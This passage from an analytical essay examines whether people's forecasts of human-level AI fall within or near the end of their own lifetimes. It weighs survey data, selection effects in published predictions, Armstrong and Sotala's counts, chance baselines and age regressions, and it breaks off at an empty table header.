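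| AI researchers | 2023 | As in 2022 | 2047 | 24 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Four-part test that includes robotics | 2033 | 7 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As for the experts | 2047, if before 2100 | 21 |

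The surveys of researchers, like the ones Bostrom reported, asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Some of these forecasts use definitions that differ too much to compare. The experts' median moved from 2040 in 2012–13 to 2050 in 2026, which looks a little like Bostrom's receding date, but a harder question could account for the whole delay. The earlier date was for machines that match a typical human in most professions, and the later one was for machines that beat nine out of ten professionals in every non-physical profession, a much higher standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wording of the question made a difference of 69 years in 2023, when researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of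 all occupations.

Comparing answers to the same question is safer. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the horizon on Metaculus fell from 50 years in 2020 to 7 in February 2026. Among AI researchers, it fell from 36.6 years in AI Impacts' 2022 survey to about 24 a year later. If forecasts stayed a fixed distance ahead, the predicted dates would have moved about six years later on Metaculus and one year later among researchers. Instead, they moved nearly four decades earlier on Metaculus and more than one decade earlier among researchers. Sarma and colleagues find the same direction in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, in a review that language models drafted and RAND researchers checked.

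The fall on Metaculus may overstate how far people in general have changed their minds. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, and considers the site's definition too strict about robots and too lenient about long, independent work. The dates have also moved in both directions. In the year to February 2026, the Metaculus median moved two years later, faster than the one year per year that Bostrom described. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, also moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. Forecasters who simply added twenty to the current year would not move their dates back and forth.

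The exception is the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its medians are 24 and 21 years ahead, inside the old band of 16 to 25, but they assume that before 2100 more than half of the panel would agree that such an AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance and, if it does happen, a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. An overall probability of 50 percent therefore requires a conditional probability of 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8), which linear interpolation between those dates puts at about 2057, or 31 years ahead. The definition also requires the AI to cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

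The same experts may have underestimated short-term progress. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 an AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was about 18 minutes short of the forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

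The leaders of AI companies fit the career-incentive explanation least well. In January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, they were predicting human-level AI in two to five years. That is much too soon for most of them to have retired, although a near date may help them raise money. The earliest predicted date is January 2027.

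## The view that the pattern comes from whose forecasts get counted

Newspaper readers are most likely to come across forecasts from the leaders of AI companies, who name some of the nearest dates. An academic who expects human-level AI in 2090 may never have mentioned it outside her department. Anyone who collects published predictions may therefore find too many near dates, even if every forecaster is honest and none has thought about their own death. Since near dates mostly fall within the lifetimes of the people who name them, the collection will seem to confirm Kelly's law.

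On this view, the pattern is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some forecasts are more likely than others to become public or be collected. The pattern should shrink or vanish when researchers ask everyone in a group for a date instead of relying on forecasts that people volunteer.

### Who speaks in public

When Armstrong posted *AI timeline predictions*, a reader suggested separating people who had volunteered a date from those who had answered a survey, since people who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* develops the same idea. Someone who expects AI to transform society in ten years will worry more than someone who expects it in a century, and will probably talk about it more often. People also like to state beliefs they think others don't share, which favours surprising dates.

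Surveys should have less of this selection bias. Respondents usually answer anonymously, have often agreed to take part before seeing the questions, and spend a few minutes rather than the months it takes to write a book. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with public statements by similar people, and estimated very roughly that the median date from surveys was less than a decade later than the median from statements.

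The estimate is based on seven comparisons. In three, the survey had mixed participants, and its median fell inside the range that the public statements suggested. The table gives AI Impacts' figures for the other four. AGI researchers work on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with broad abilities, rather than on narrower problems.

| Survey | Median in public statements | Median in survey | Difference in years |
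|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews with AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel's interviews with AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09, of AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Bainbridge's survey, mainly of people outside AI | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

Kruel's interviews appear in both sets of data, so the first two rows partly compare the interviews with themselves. The largest difference, for Bainbridge's respondents, is the least reliable because AI Impacts had very few public statements from people outside AI. It uses a median of 2062 for them here but gives 2101 for those who spoke from 2000 onwards, which would make Bainbridge's respondents 16 years earlier than the people who spoke in public. Only the AGI-09 row, with a difference of seven years, has neither problem. The true gap could be somewhat larger, because dates taken from public statements can be later than the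 speaker really expects. "Less than a decade" is therefore little more than a reasonable guess.

### Who enters the field

A student who thinks human-level AI is a century away has a good reason to work on something else. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers therefore tend to be people who were optimistic before they knew much about the subject. Suppose a thousand students honestly guess the date, some too early and some too late, and those who guess early are more likely to join the field. The field's average guess will be too early, even though nobody in it engaged in wishful thinking. Since a career lasts about forty years, those who join hoping to help build such a machine will mostly expect it within their own lifetimes.

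The groups differ in the expected direction. Among public statements made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that the gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group, but at least sixty between the least optimistic. The two groups made most of the 41 statements since 2000, with 13 from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. AI Impacts concludes that the collected predictions are probably too early by "roughly decades".

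That conclusion seems too confident. AI Impacts concedes that AGI researchers may have expected AI sooner because they knew more about it. The Metaculus forecast has since moved to 2033 too, though for its own definition, so it is no longer obvious that the AGI researchers were the ones who were wrong. AI Impacts also did not check whether the AGI researchers had simply made their predictions earlier in the period. It notes that another survey found little difference between computer scientists and other academics. Sarma and colleagues repeat the warning about optimistic researchers in their 2026 review, but they cite AI Impacts rather than any newer measurement.

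There is some evidence that the two groups differed in their optimism about progress, not just in the dates they forecast. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports on the 2012–13 surveys that Bostrom cited, which asked respondents to assume that human-level AI already existed. Respondents from an AGI conference then gave a median chance of 90 percent that machines would greatly surpass humans within the following thirty years, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 50 percent.

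Recent surveys show much smaller differences between professions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists on questions about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about 20. However, the groups were small, so the panel could have missed moderate differences. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies.

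Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed AI company employees, academic economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They also found much more disagreement within the groups than between them. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. But people who expect the same growth can still disagree about AI, so this is only indirect evidence about the dates they would predict.

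Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they did not choose AI as a career. Where they differed from Murphy's experts, they usually expected less progress, which fits the career explanation. By spring 2026, this no longer held for every question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would complete, with an 80 percent success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. The superforecasters' median for human-level AI was also slightly earlier.

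Interest in AI may matter more than profession. 80,000 Hours describes two groups of skilled forecasters who used the same definition of human-level AI. In 2022, superforecasters with no particular expertise in AI gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by the late 2040s. In 2023, a group called Samotsvety, whose members had studied AI much more closely, gave it about a 28 percent chance of arriving by 2030. Some of that gap must come from the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts, since Samotsvety's dates had moved considerably earlier within the year.

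The contrast between company staff and company leaders is larger. Murphy and colleagues report that most of their panel rejects the leaders' short timelines. If industry employees answer surveys much as academics do, the near dates in public debate probably owe more to whose forecasts get publicity than to who chose a career in the field. The leaders may be sincere, but if they are exaggerating, the forecasts themselves are biased and selection only makes them more prominent.

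### What a search turns up

Where someone looks for forecasts also affects the dates they find. Kelly looked for forecasts of the "singularity" and found mostly those of enthusiasts, since few other people use the word.

How a survey recruits people can have the same effect. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 people, most of whom had heard about it through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The 2023 survey of published AI researchers, which used nearly the same definition, had a median of 2047. The AI Digest group answered later, after more progress, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 17 years. Wishful thinking also doesn't look like the main reason, because three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to extremely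 bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

A search for predictions that AI will arrive by some date also misses people who say it won't. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to AI Impacts, the database that Armstrong and Sotala used recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. The database also contained several 70-year predictions from a group whose members had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Only the first answer became a dated prediction, so the 70-year figure came from the questionnaire.

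Sceptics' forecasts can go missing from a collection even when the collector is careful. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about life in 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The others have no reason to, because it doesn't exist yet in the world they are describing. A reader of all ten books would find five predictions, all of them for AI before 2050.

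### What journalists print

AI Impacts suspects that publishers prefer more alarming claims, and so nearer dates, but offers no measurement. News coverage only partly fits this suspicion. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the milestone "could come as early as 2026", but gives much of the story to people who disagree. It reports a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would be enough, though some of them may still have expected AI soon by another route. Gizmodo likewise presented Murphy's panel as a correction to the AI leaders with "the loudest microphones".

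Journalists evidently do print slower forecasts, but in both stories the slower forecast was news because it contradicted a famous person's near date. A professor's forecast of AI in 2080 makes a poor headline on its own. Someone who later searched the archives for named people and the dates they predicted would find Amodei more easily than any of the survey's respondents.

### A worked example with invented numbers

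Suppose 100 people have honest opinions about when a breakthrough will come. Half are 30 and can expect to live another 50 years, and half are 65 and can expect another 19. Opinions do not depend on age, so each row of the table contains ten people of each age. People are less likely to publish a prediction the further away its date is. All the figures are made up.

| Honest horizon | People | Chance of publishing | Published predictions | Who would live to see it |
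|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20 | 80% | 16 | Both ages |
| 15 years | 20 | 50% | 10 | Both ages |
| 45 years | 20 | 30% | 6 | 30-year-olds only |
| 90 years | 20 | 20% | 4 | Neither |
| 150 years | 20 | 10% | 2 | Neither |

Of the 100 people, 50 expect the breakthrough within their own lifetimes. They are the 40 people with horizons of 5 or 15 years and the ten 30-year-olds with a horizon of 45 years. Of the 38 published predictions, 29 (76 percent) fall within the forecaster's lifetime. The median horizon drops from 45 years among all 100 people to 15 years among the published predictions. Kelly's law would look well supported, although nobody has changed an opinion or adjusted a date.

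This filter is much stronger than anything AI Impacts found, since it moves the median by thirty years rather than less than ten. If the chance of publishing fell only from 50 percent to 30 percent, in equal steps, 23 of 40 published predictions (58 percent) would fall within the forecaster's lifetime. A realistic amount of selection might therefore turn an even split into a modest majority. That would fit the "most" in Kelly's law, but not the pattern without exceptions that Brooks remembered.

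### Dates near the forecaster's own death

Selection does much less to explain the claim that predictions cluster near the end of the predictor's life. In the example with the harsher filter, 20 of the 100 people expect the breakthrough in the last five years of their lives: the ten 65-year-olds who say 15 years and the ten 30-year-olds who say 45. Among the 38 people whose forecasts are published, 8 do, so the share rises only from 20 to 21 percent. It rises among the 65-year-olds, because a date near the end of their lives is also soon, and falls among the 30-year-olds. The median published horizon is 15 years at both ages. If hope of escaping death set the date, the 30-year-olds should be predicting something closer to 50 years.

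Another possible filter is that people only talk about breakthroughs they expect to live to see. Published dates would then stop at the forecaster's expected death, much as they would if forecasters chose dates out of hope. But the earlier dates would still be spread out rather than clustered in the forecaster's final years. A private survey could also distinguish the two explanations, because people who had kept quiet about later dates would give them when asked.

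Selection by age is the more plausible way to get a cluster near death. Audiences tend to listen to established people, many of whom are in their fifties or sixties. If everyone says "twenty years", whatever their age, a small chart of eminent men could show predicted dates clustering near the ends of their lives. This explanation requires both selection by age and forecasts a fixed number of years ahead, and the cluster would disappear if younger forecasters were added to the chart.

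Some selection also favours distant dates. AI Impacts expects publication to favour surprising predictions, which include very long ones as well as very short ones. Concern for reputation could have a similar effect if cautious researchers keep their five-year forecasts to themselves. Twelve of the 95 predictions in Armstrong's dataset were for more than 75 years ahead, which almost no adult forecaster would live to see.

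## Whether predicted dates bunch near the forecaster's death more than chance would produce

A forecaster who always predicts a breakthrough in "twenty years" will, at 55, name the year he turns 75. If he can expect to live to 80, that date falls five years before his expected death, and he seems to have chosen it so that the breakthrough would come in time to save him. But he also said "twenty years" at 35, when it put the date 25 years before his expected death.

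The gap, meaning the predicted year minus the expected year of death, makes it easier to see how this happens. A person's remaining years are the expected age at death minus the present age, so

gap = horizon + age − expected age at death.

If forecasters choose dates in the hope of escaping death, the horizon roughly equals their remaining years, and the gap is near zero at every age. If they predict a fixed number of years ahead, the horizon stays the same and the gap rises by one year with each year of age. The table compares the two patterns for people who expect to die at 80, with a fixed horizon of twenty years.

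| Age | Horizon if death sets the date | Gap | Fixed horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 | −30 |
| 45 | 35 | 0 | 20 | −15 |
| 55 | 25 | 0 | 20 | −5 |
| 65 | 15 | 0 | 20 | +5 |
| 75 | 5 | 0 | 20 | +15 |

At 55 and 65 the two views give gaps only five years apart, which is too small a difference to detect in forecasts this rough. At 30 the difference is thirty years. (The real rise would be slightly slower than one year per year of age, because the expected age at death also goes up as people get older.)

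If the pattern arises because near dates get more publicity, the gap should still rise with age, but with a wide scatter.

### Counts of predictions before and after death

Armstrong first looked for the pattern in data that didn't include the forecasters' ages. He guessed that most of them were not in their fifties or sixties, so most had predicted that AI would arrive some time before their own deaths. In *AI timeline predictions*, he took this as evidence against the Maes-Garreau law. If he guessed right, it would be evidence against the claim that predicted dates cluster near the forecaster's death, but it is also what Kelly's law predicts.

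Sotala then found the ages in another file and shared an analysis in the comments on the same post. Assuming that everyone lives to 80, he checked whether each predicted date came before the forecaster's death. He did this for all the predictions he could classify, and again using only each person's earliest prediction. Armstrong, in his updated post, and Armstrong and Sotala, in their later paper, instead counted how many dates fell within five years of the expected death on either side.

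| What they counted | Result | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI before expected death, all predictions | 31 of 65 (48%) | Within-lifetime |
| AI before expected death, one prediction per person | 19 of 46 (41%) | Within-lifetime |
| AI within five years of expected death, post | 6 of 37 (16%) | End-of-life |
| AI within five years of expected death, paper | 12 of 55 (22%) | End-of-life |

On Sotala's figures, Kelly's law narrowly fails for human-level AI, but the way he chose the 65 predictions was slightly unfair to Kelly. Sotala included a prediction if he knew the forecaster's age, or if the date was so late that the forecaster would obviously be dead. Forecasters of unknown age could therefore only count against Kelly's law. Armstrong mentions in *AI timeline prediction data* that the database contains his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stands by. That prediction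 would qualify even if his age were unknown. Sotala's rule excluded a prediction of AI within five years if the forecaster's age was unknown, even though the forecaster would almost certainly live to that date.

About ten of the 65 predictions probably came from people of unknown age. Excluding them would raise the share of predicted dates that fall before the forecaster's death from under half to 56 percent (31 of 55), or to 51 percent (19 of 37) with one prediction per person.

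Sotala removed 19 repeat predictions, reducing the total from 65 to 46. Of those 19, 12 (63 percent) had put AI within the forecaster's lifetime, compared with 41 percent of first predictions. This fits the idea that people who expect AI soon talk about it more often, but it is weak evidence because Sotala dropped the repeats to keep a very small number of people from dominating the result.

### Why the post has 37 predictions and the paper 55

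Neither the post nor the paper explains the difference. Most likely, the paper kept repeat predictions and the post dropped them. Armstrong and Sotala say they kept the predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, which would exclude people of unknown age. The paper's 55 predictions are ten fewer than Sotala's 65, and the post's 37 people are nine fewer than his 46. Those numbers match if nine people of unknown age had made ten predictions between them.

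Grace's AI Impacts post *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) confirms that the database has more than one entry each for Kurzweil, Brooks, Moravec, Good and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. If the paper kept such repeats, they made up 18 of its 55 predictions, and six of those 18 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, about twice the rate among first predictions.

Kurzweil's case suggests how this could happen. He was born in 1948, so on Sotala's assumption he dies in 2028, and he has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Each entry with that date would add another match to the count, although all of them record the same opinion from one man. The post's 6 of 37 is therefore the better figure.

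Grace mainly examined a different mistake in the same paper. Armstrong and Sotala thought they had compared 62 experts with 33 non-experts, but the spreadsheet column they used seems to have recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Grace found only about ten obviously doubtful entries among the 95, although five people appear in both groups. She still thought the labels matched expertise too loosely for the comparison to show much about experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agree that they found similar horizons in the two groups because of an error.

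The lifespan test doesn't use that column, and the preference for medium-range dates doesn't depend on it either. Armstrong sorted the predictions again by type of forecaster, and Grace reports that 36 percent of them still lay 10 to 25 years ahead. The share ranged from 54 percent among AGI researchers to 13 percent among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

### The 37 gaps

In the comments, Sotala listed the gap for each of the 37 forecasters. The gaps run from −41 years, for two people who expected AI four decades before their deaths, to +184 years. The median is +2 years.

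| Gap in years | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| Below −20 | 6 |
| −20 to −11 | 3 |
| −10 to −1 | 7 |
| 0 to +9 | 7 |
| +10 to +19 | 3 |
| +20 or more | 11 |

The gaps are more concentrated around zero than Sotala thought when he called them "pretty evenly distributed". Fourteen of the 37 lie between −10 and +9 years, or seven per decade, compared with three in the decade before and three in the decade after. Armstrong's impression that most of the gaps were decades away from zero is also slightly wrong, since only 18 of the 37 were 20 years or more away.

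Someone who believed the end-of-life claim could fairly cite that hump, but its shape doesn't fit a hope of rescue, since a forecaster hoping to be saved would need AI to arrive before he died. Seven forecasters put AI in the decade before their expected death and seven in the decade starting with the year of death. Of the six predictions within five years of expected death, one came before the year of death, two fell in that year, and three came later.

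The hump also does not peak at the expected death. The 11 years centred on that date contain six predictions, while the ten years just outside them, five on each side, contain eight. The predictions also continue past the expected death, whereas they would stop there if people kept quiet about breakthroughs they expected to miss.

Predicted dates can cluster near forecasters' expected deaths simply because of the forecasters' ages and usual horizons. If a 50-year-old expected to live to 80 predicts AI in thirty years, the gap between the predicted date and the expected death is zero, and thirty years was the median horizon in AI Impacts' cleaned version of the data. If many forecasters were around 50, many gaps would be small whether or not anyone was thinking about death. Armstrong noticed that fifty-year-olds in his graph were perhaps more likely than others to predict AI just within their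 lifetimes, and called the effect very weak. A habit of saying "twenty-five years" or "thirty years" at every age would produce that effect.

The gaps at other ages are more informative. Sotala also plotted the gaps against age and found that younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes. He remarked that this "makes sense", and it does if how far ahead people predict has little to do with their age. If people chose dates based on when they expected to die, the young would have named later dates and their gaps would have been no more negative than anyone else's. He didn't report how steeply the gap rose with age, so his plot cannot rule out a small adjustment for age.

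### What happens if people live longer

The assumed age at death affects Kelly's claim far more than the end-of-life claim. If everyone lives five years longer, every gap falls by five years. The table shows the effect of such shifts on Sotala's 37 gaps.

| Assumed age at death | AI before death | AI within five years of death |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 9 (24%) | 8 (22%) |
| 80 | 16 (43%) | 6 (16%) |
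| 85 | 21 (57%) | 7 (19%) |
| 90 | 23 (62%) | 3 (8%) |
| 100 | 26 (70%) | 3 (8%) |

(The 16 at age 80 leaves out two forecasters whose date fell in the year of death. Even with them, the total is one short of the 19 that Sotala's other count implies. The shifted figures are approximate for the oldest forecasters, because Sotala treated anyone past 80 as dying in the year of the prediction.)

Kelly's law fails if forecasters are assumed to die at 80 but passes if they are assumed to die at 85, an age that a healthy 60-year-old forecaster could reasonably expect to reach. No assumed age at death brings the share of predicted dates within five years of death to a quarter. Kelly's assumption of 100 gives the best result in the table for his law but ties for the worst on the end-of-life claim. This fits poorly with the story that *The Maes-Garreau Point* uses to introduce the law, in which dates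 "cluster right before" the forecasters' expected deaths.

### The chance baseline

These percentages don't show whether forecasters were influenced by their own mortality. Armstrong (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, rejected the law because he would have expected "a lot more clumping around zero". That is a good argument against Brooks's story, in which every date matched, but it doesn't rule out the more modest claim that some forecasters adjust their dates to their lifespans, because Armstrong didn't work out how much clumping there would be if no forecasters made that adjustment.

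The missing figure is the chance baseline, the share of predictions that would fall near the forecaster's death if age had no influence on the predicted date. An analyst can calculate it by randomly re-pairing the forecasters' real ages with the real horizons, the number of years ahead each prediction looked. Each shuffle breaks any link between age and horizon but preserves everything else, including a general preference for "twenty years". The baseline is the average share near death over many shuffles, and the proportion of shuffles with a share at least as high as the real one shows how likely chance would be to produce such a result.

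Two invented groups of four people, all expecting to die at 80, show why this matters.

| Group | Ages | Horizons, in the same order | Really within five years of death | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35, 50, 60, 70 | 45, 30, 20, 10 | 4 of 4 | 25% |
| B | 55, 58, 60, 62 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 4 of 4 | 100% |

In both groups, every prediction falls within five years of the forecaster's death. Each group has four ages and four horizons, which makes 16 possible pairs. In group A, only four of those pairs put the predicted date that close to death, so the actual result is far above chance. In group B all 16 do, so pairing ages and horizons at random would produce the same result.

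The same reasoning applies to how widely the gaps vary:

Var(gap) = Var(horizon) + Var(years left) − 2 Cov(horizon, years left).

Here Var is the variance, a measure of spread, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when forecasters with more years left to live give longer horizons. Shuffling makes the covariance zero on average. If forecasters choose dates out of hope of escaping death, the covariance should be large and positive, and the real gaps should be much closer together than the shuffled ones.

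A reader of *AI timeline predictions* asked whether the share of predictions within the forecaster's lifetime was more or less than one would get by pairing predictions with ages at random. The reply was "Looks roughly like it", with a link to another comment, apparently the one in which Sotala had listed the gaps and judged them by eye. The reported result is therefore that the real share was about what chance would give, but the reply included no shuffled percentage to compare with 31 of 65 or 19 of 46. The question also concerned Kelly's claim and did not cover how many predictions would fall within five years of death by chance.

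AI Impacts provides firmer evidence. In its cleaned dataset, the correlation between age and horizon was −0.017, close to the zero that shuffling would produce on average. The real predictions therefore probably look much like shuffled ones, and the baseline for the six of 37 is probably close to 16 percent. However, AI Impacts did not repeat the count on its own data, and a few horizons of a century or more can obscure a modest relationship among the rest. The full calculation would be quick, since pairing each of the 37 ages with each of the 37 horizons gives only 1,369 pairs.

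### What so small a sample could have missed

A sample of 37 predictions gives only a rough estimate. If they were a random sample of such forecasts, the six dated near the forecaster's death would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 31 percent for the true share. On the same assumption, the 19 of 46 predictions dated within the forecaster's lifetime would give an interval of about 28 to 56 percent, which includes a small majority.

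Suppose the chance baseline is 15 percent, and that one forecaster in ten picks a date close to his own death while the other nine ignore it. The true share of predictions near death would then be 23.5 percent, but a sample of 37 would still contain six or fewer about one time in five. If two forecasters in ten did it, the true share would be 32 percent, and a sample would contain six or fewer only about one time in forty. The data therefore make it unlikely that a fifth of forecasters set their dates this way, but they can't exclude a tenth.

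Armstrong's midpoint rule could also have hidden some matches. If a 40-year-old says that AI will arrive "within forty years", using the end of that period gives a gap of zero, which fits the end-of-life claim perfectly, while using the midpoint gives −20. In his post on the data, Armstrong encouraged readers to settle on their criteria and then make their own estimates. A second set of estimates would show how many of the 37 gaps depend on his judgement.

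Keeping only each person's earliest prediction stops Kurzweil from counting several times, but it also discards what people said later in life. If the thought of death begins to affect forecasts only when people reach 60 or 70, their later predictions are the most likely to show the effect.

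## Whether older forecasters name nearer dates

If forecasters choose dates they expect to live to see, older people should name nearer dates than younger people who answer the same question in the same year.

Older and younger forecasters have to be asked at the same time for a fair comparison, because opinion can change much faster than people age. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date came 12 years nearer while the respondents got about a year older.

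### The correlation among published predictions

In its cleaned collection of AI predictions, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between forecasters' ages and how many years away they predicted AI to be. A correlation of −1 would mean that this number fell in a straight line as age rose, and 0 would mean no straight-line relation. Older forecasters therefore had only a very slight tendency to expect AI sooner.

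If everyone named the year of their own expected death, the correlation would be close to −1. But forecasters also disagree about AI for reasons that have nothing to do with death, and this weakens the correlation:

correlation = −*b* × (spread of ages ÷ spread of horizons),

where *b* is the number of years that forecasters on average take off the horizon for each extra year of age, and the spreads are standard deviations. Suppose the ages have a standard deviation of 12 years and the horizons one of 26, which is what Armstrong and colleagues reported for predicted dates up to 2100. If forecasters took off a full year for each year of age, the correlation would be −0.46. If half of them did so and the rest ignored their age, it would be −0.23. If only a tenth did, it would be −0.05, which nobody could tell apart from −0.017 in a collection this small.

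Even if AI Impacts knew the forecaster's age for all 65 predictions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.26 to 0.23. That interval excludes the correlation of −0.46 in the first case but not the −0.23 in the second. AI Impacts concludes that the Maes-Garreau law is either very weak for human-level AI or "being masked by some other effect", and on this evidence the second possibility is worth taking seriously.

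A few very long horizons could mask a tendency for older forecasters to name nearer dates. If five people aged 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 all expect to die at 80 and predict AI in exactly 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 years, the correlation between age and horizon is −1. Adding a 65-year-old who predicts AI in 200 years changes the correlation to +0.21, although five of the six still predict AI in the year they expect to die. Ranking the horizons from shortest to longest, instead of using the number of years, would bring back a clear negative relation (−0.43).

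Real forecasts contain such outliers. The 2012–13 surveys in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* had a median date of 2040 but a mean of 2081, with a standard deviation of 153 years, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000.

The collection also mixes predictions from different decades, and the few from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. If those early forecasters were younger than later ones, their optimism would have made young forecasters look more optimistic, which would have hidden some anchoring. If they were older, their optimism would have produced a false sign of anchoring.

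### Surveys of researchers

Surveys avoid mixing forecasts from different decades and reduce the selection effect. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 about when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Seniority, counted in years since a respondent began a PhD, did not significantly predict the answer (coefficient 0.097, standard error 0.131, *p* = 0.47). Because the analysis used the logarithm of the forecast horizon and standardised the inputs, the coefficient means that a researcher one standard deviation more senior gave a horizon about 10 percent longer, with a confidence interval from 15 percent shorter to 42 percent longer.

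In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked 289 researchers when machines would be able to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Using years since the undergraduate degree as "a proxy for age", they found that older researchers instead tended to name nearer dates, though this result isn't statistically significant either. The coefficient was −0.089 (standard error 0.077), or −0.070 (standard error 0.087) after they allowed for citations, workplace, the wording of the question and other factors. If they standardised years since the degree too, as the size of the standard errors suggests, the first figure means horizons about 9 percent shorter for each standard deviation.

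Suppose a standard deviation of seniority was eight years and a typical horizon was forty years. A researcher who shortened their horizon by a full year for each year of age would give one 20 percent shorter than a colleague eight years younger. Averaging the two surveys, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a horizon 4 percent shorter, with an interval from 16 percent shorter to 9 percent longer. Complete anchoring is therefore unlikely among these researchers, but the results are consistent with a partial effect or none.

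AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave a similar result. An online commenter who reanalysed its data found little or no correlation between years of experience in the field and predicted date, with the fitted line showing slightly later dates for more experienced respondents. The commenter noted that this was the opposite of what one would expect if everybody predicted AI for around their own retirement. However, the data were thin in places, with about ten respondents having seven years of experience, for example, and only one having eight.

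Forecasts varied much more with where respondents came from than with their seniority. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected the machines in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North America. Life expectancy in China is within a few years of that in the United States, so a wish to be alive in time can't explain the 44-year gap. Zhang and colleagues found a regional gap in the same direction, but they warn that none of their significant results would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They also found that respondents' answers implied much nearer dates when they were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability than when they were asked for the probability after a given number of years.

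### Why experience is a poor stand-in for age

Years of experience in a field are an unreliable guide to a forecaster's age. A physicist who moves into machine learning at 50 has no experience in the field and perhaps thirty years left to live, while a colleague who began a PhD at 22 may have twenty years of experience by 42. The number of years since an undergraduate degree is a better guide to age, although it is misleading for people who studied late.

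Experience may also change forecasts, apart from the effect of age. Someone who started in the 1980s has watched many confident predictions fail and may have learned to add a decade or two. Thoughts of death might lead the same person to name an earlier date. Nobody has separated these two effects, and if they cancel out, a survey would find no relation between experience and predicted date.

The larger problem is that machine-learning researchers are young. The 2016 respondents had a median career of six years. Comparing 28-year-olds with 38-year-olds gives very little evidence about a 68-year-old, for whom a breakthrough in twenty years might come too late. If people start to choose dates with death in mind only after 60, these surveys include few people who do so.

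Later rounds of the survey had several times as many respondents as the 2016 round, so a regression on age could roughly halve the margin of error. Grace and colleagues' 2023 round drew 2,778 responses. The round that AI Impacts published in September 2026 covered 1,580 researchers who had answered in December 2024, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio.hu, 2026). But that report gives only overall medians, and the Forecasting Research Institute's comparisons, described earlier, are between professions. A poll of the general public would suit the question better than any of these, since it could include hundreds of people over 70.

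### The same people three years later

Following the same people as they age avoids comparing one generation with another. Zhang and colleagues wrote again to everyone who had answered in 2016, and could match 49 people's answers to the same question. If these people had tied their predictions to when they expected to die, their dates would have stayed about the same, whereas if they had always predicted the same number of years ahead, their dates would have moved about three years later.

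Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, so the horizon grew from 46 to 57 years as the forecasters got older, which fits neither view. The change was not statistically significant in most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, and three years is a short time for studying the effect of age. Still, the result gives no sign that people shorten their forecasts as they approach death.

### Ten forecasters in 2025

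Well-known people now name dates often enough that their forecasts can be compared by age. On the forum LessWrong, the blogger jessicata collected several dozen predictions made in 2025. The table lists ten of these, all from people whose ages are publicly known, from youngest to oldest.

| Forecaster | Born | What they were dating | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
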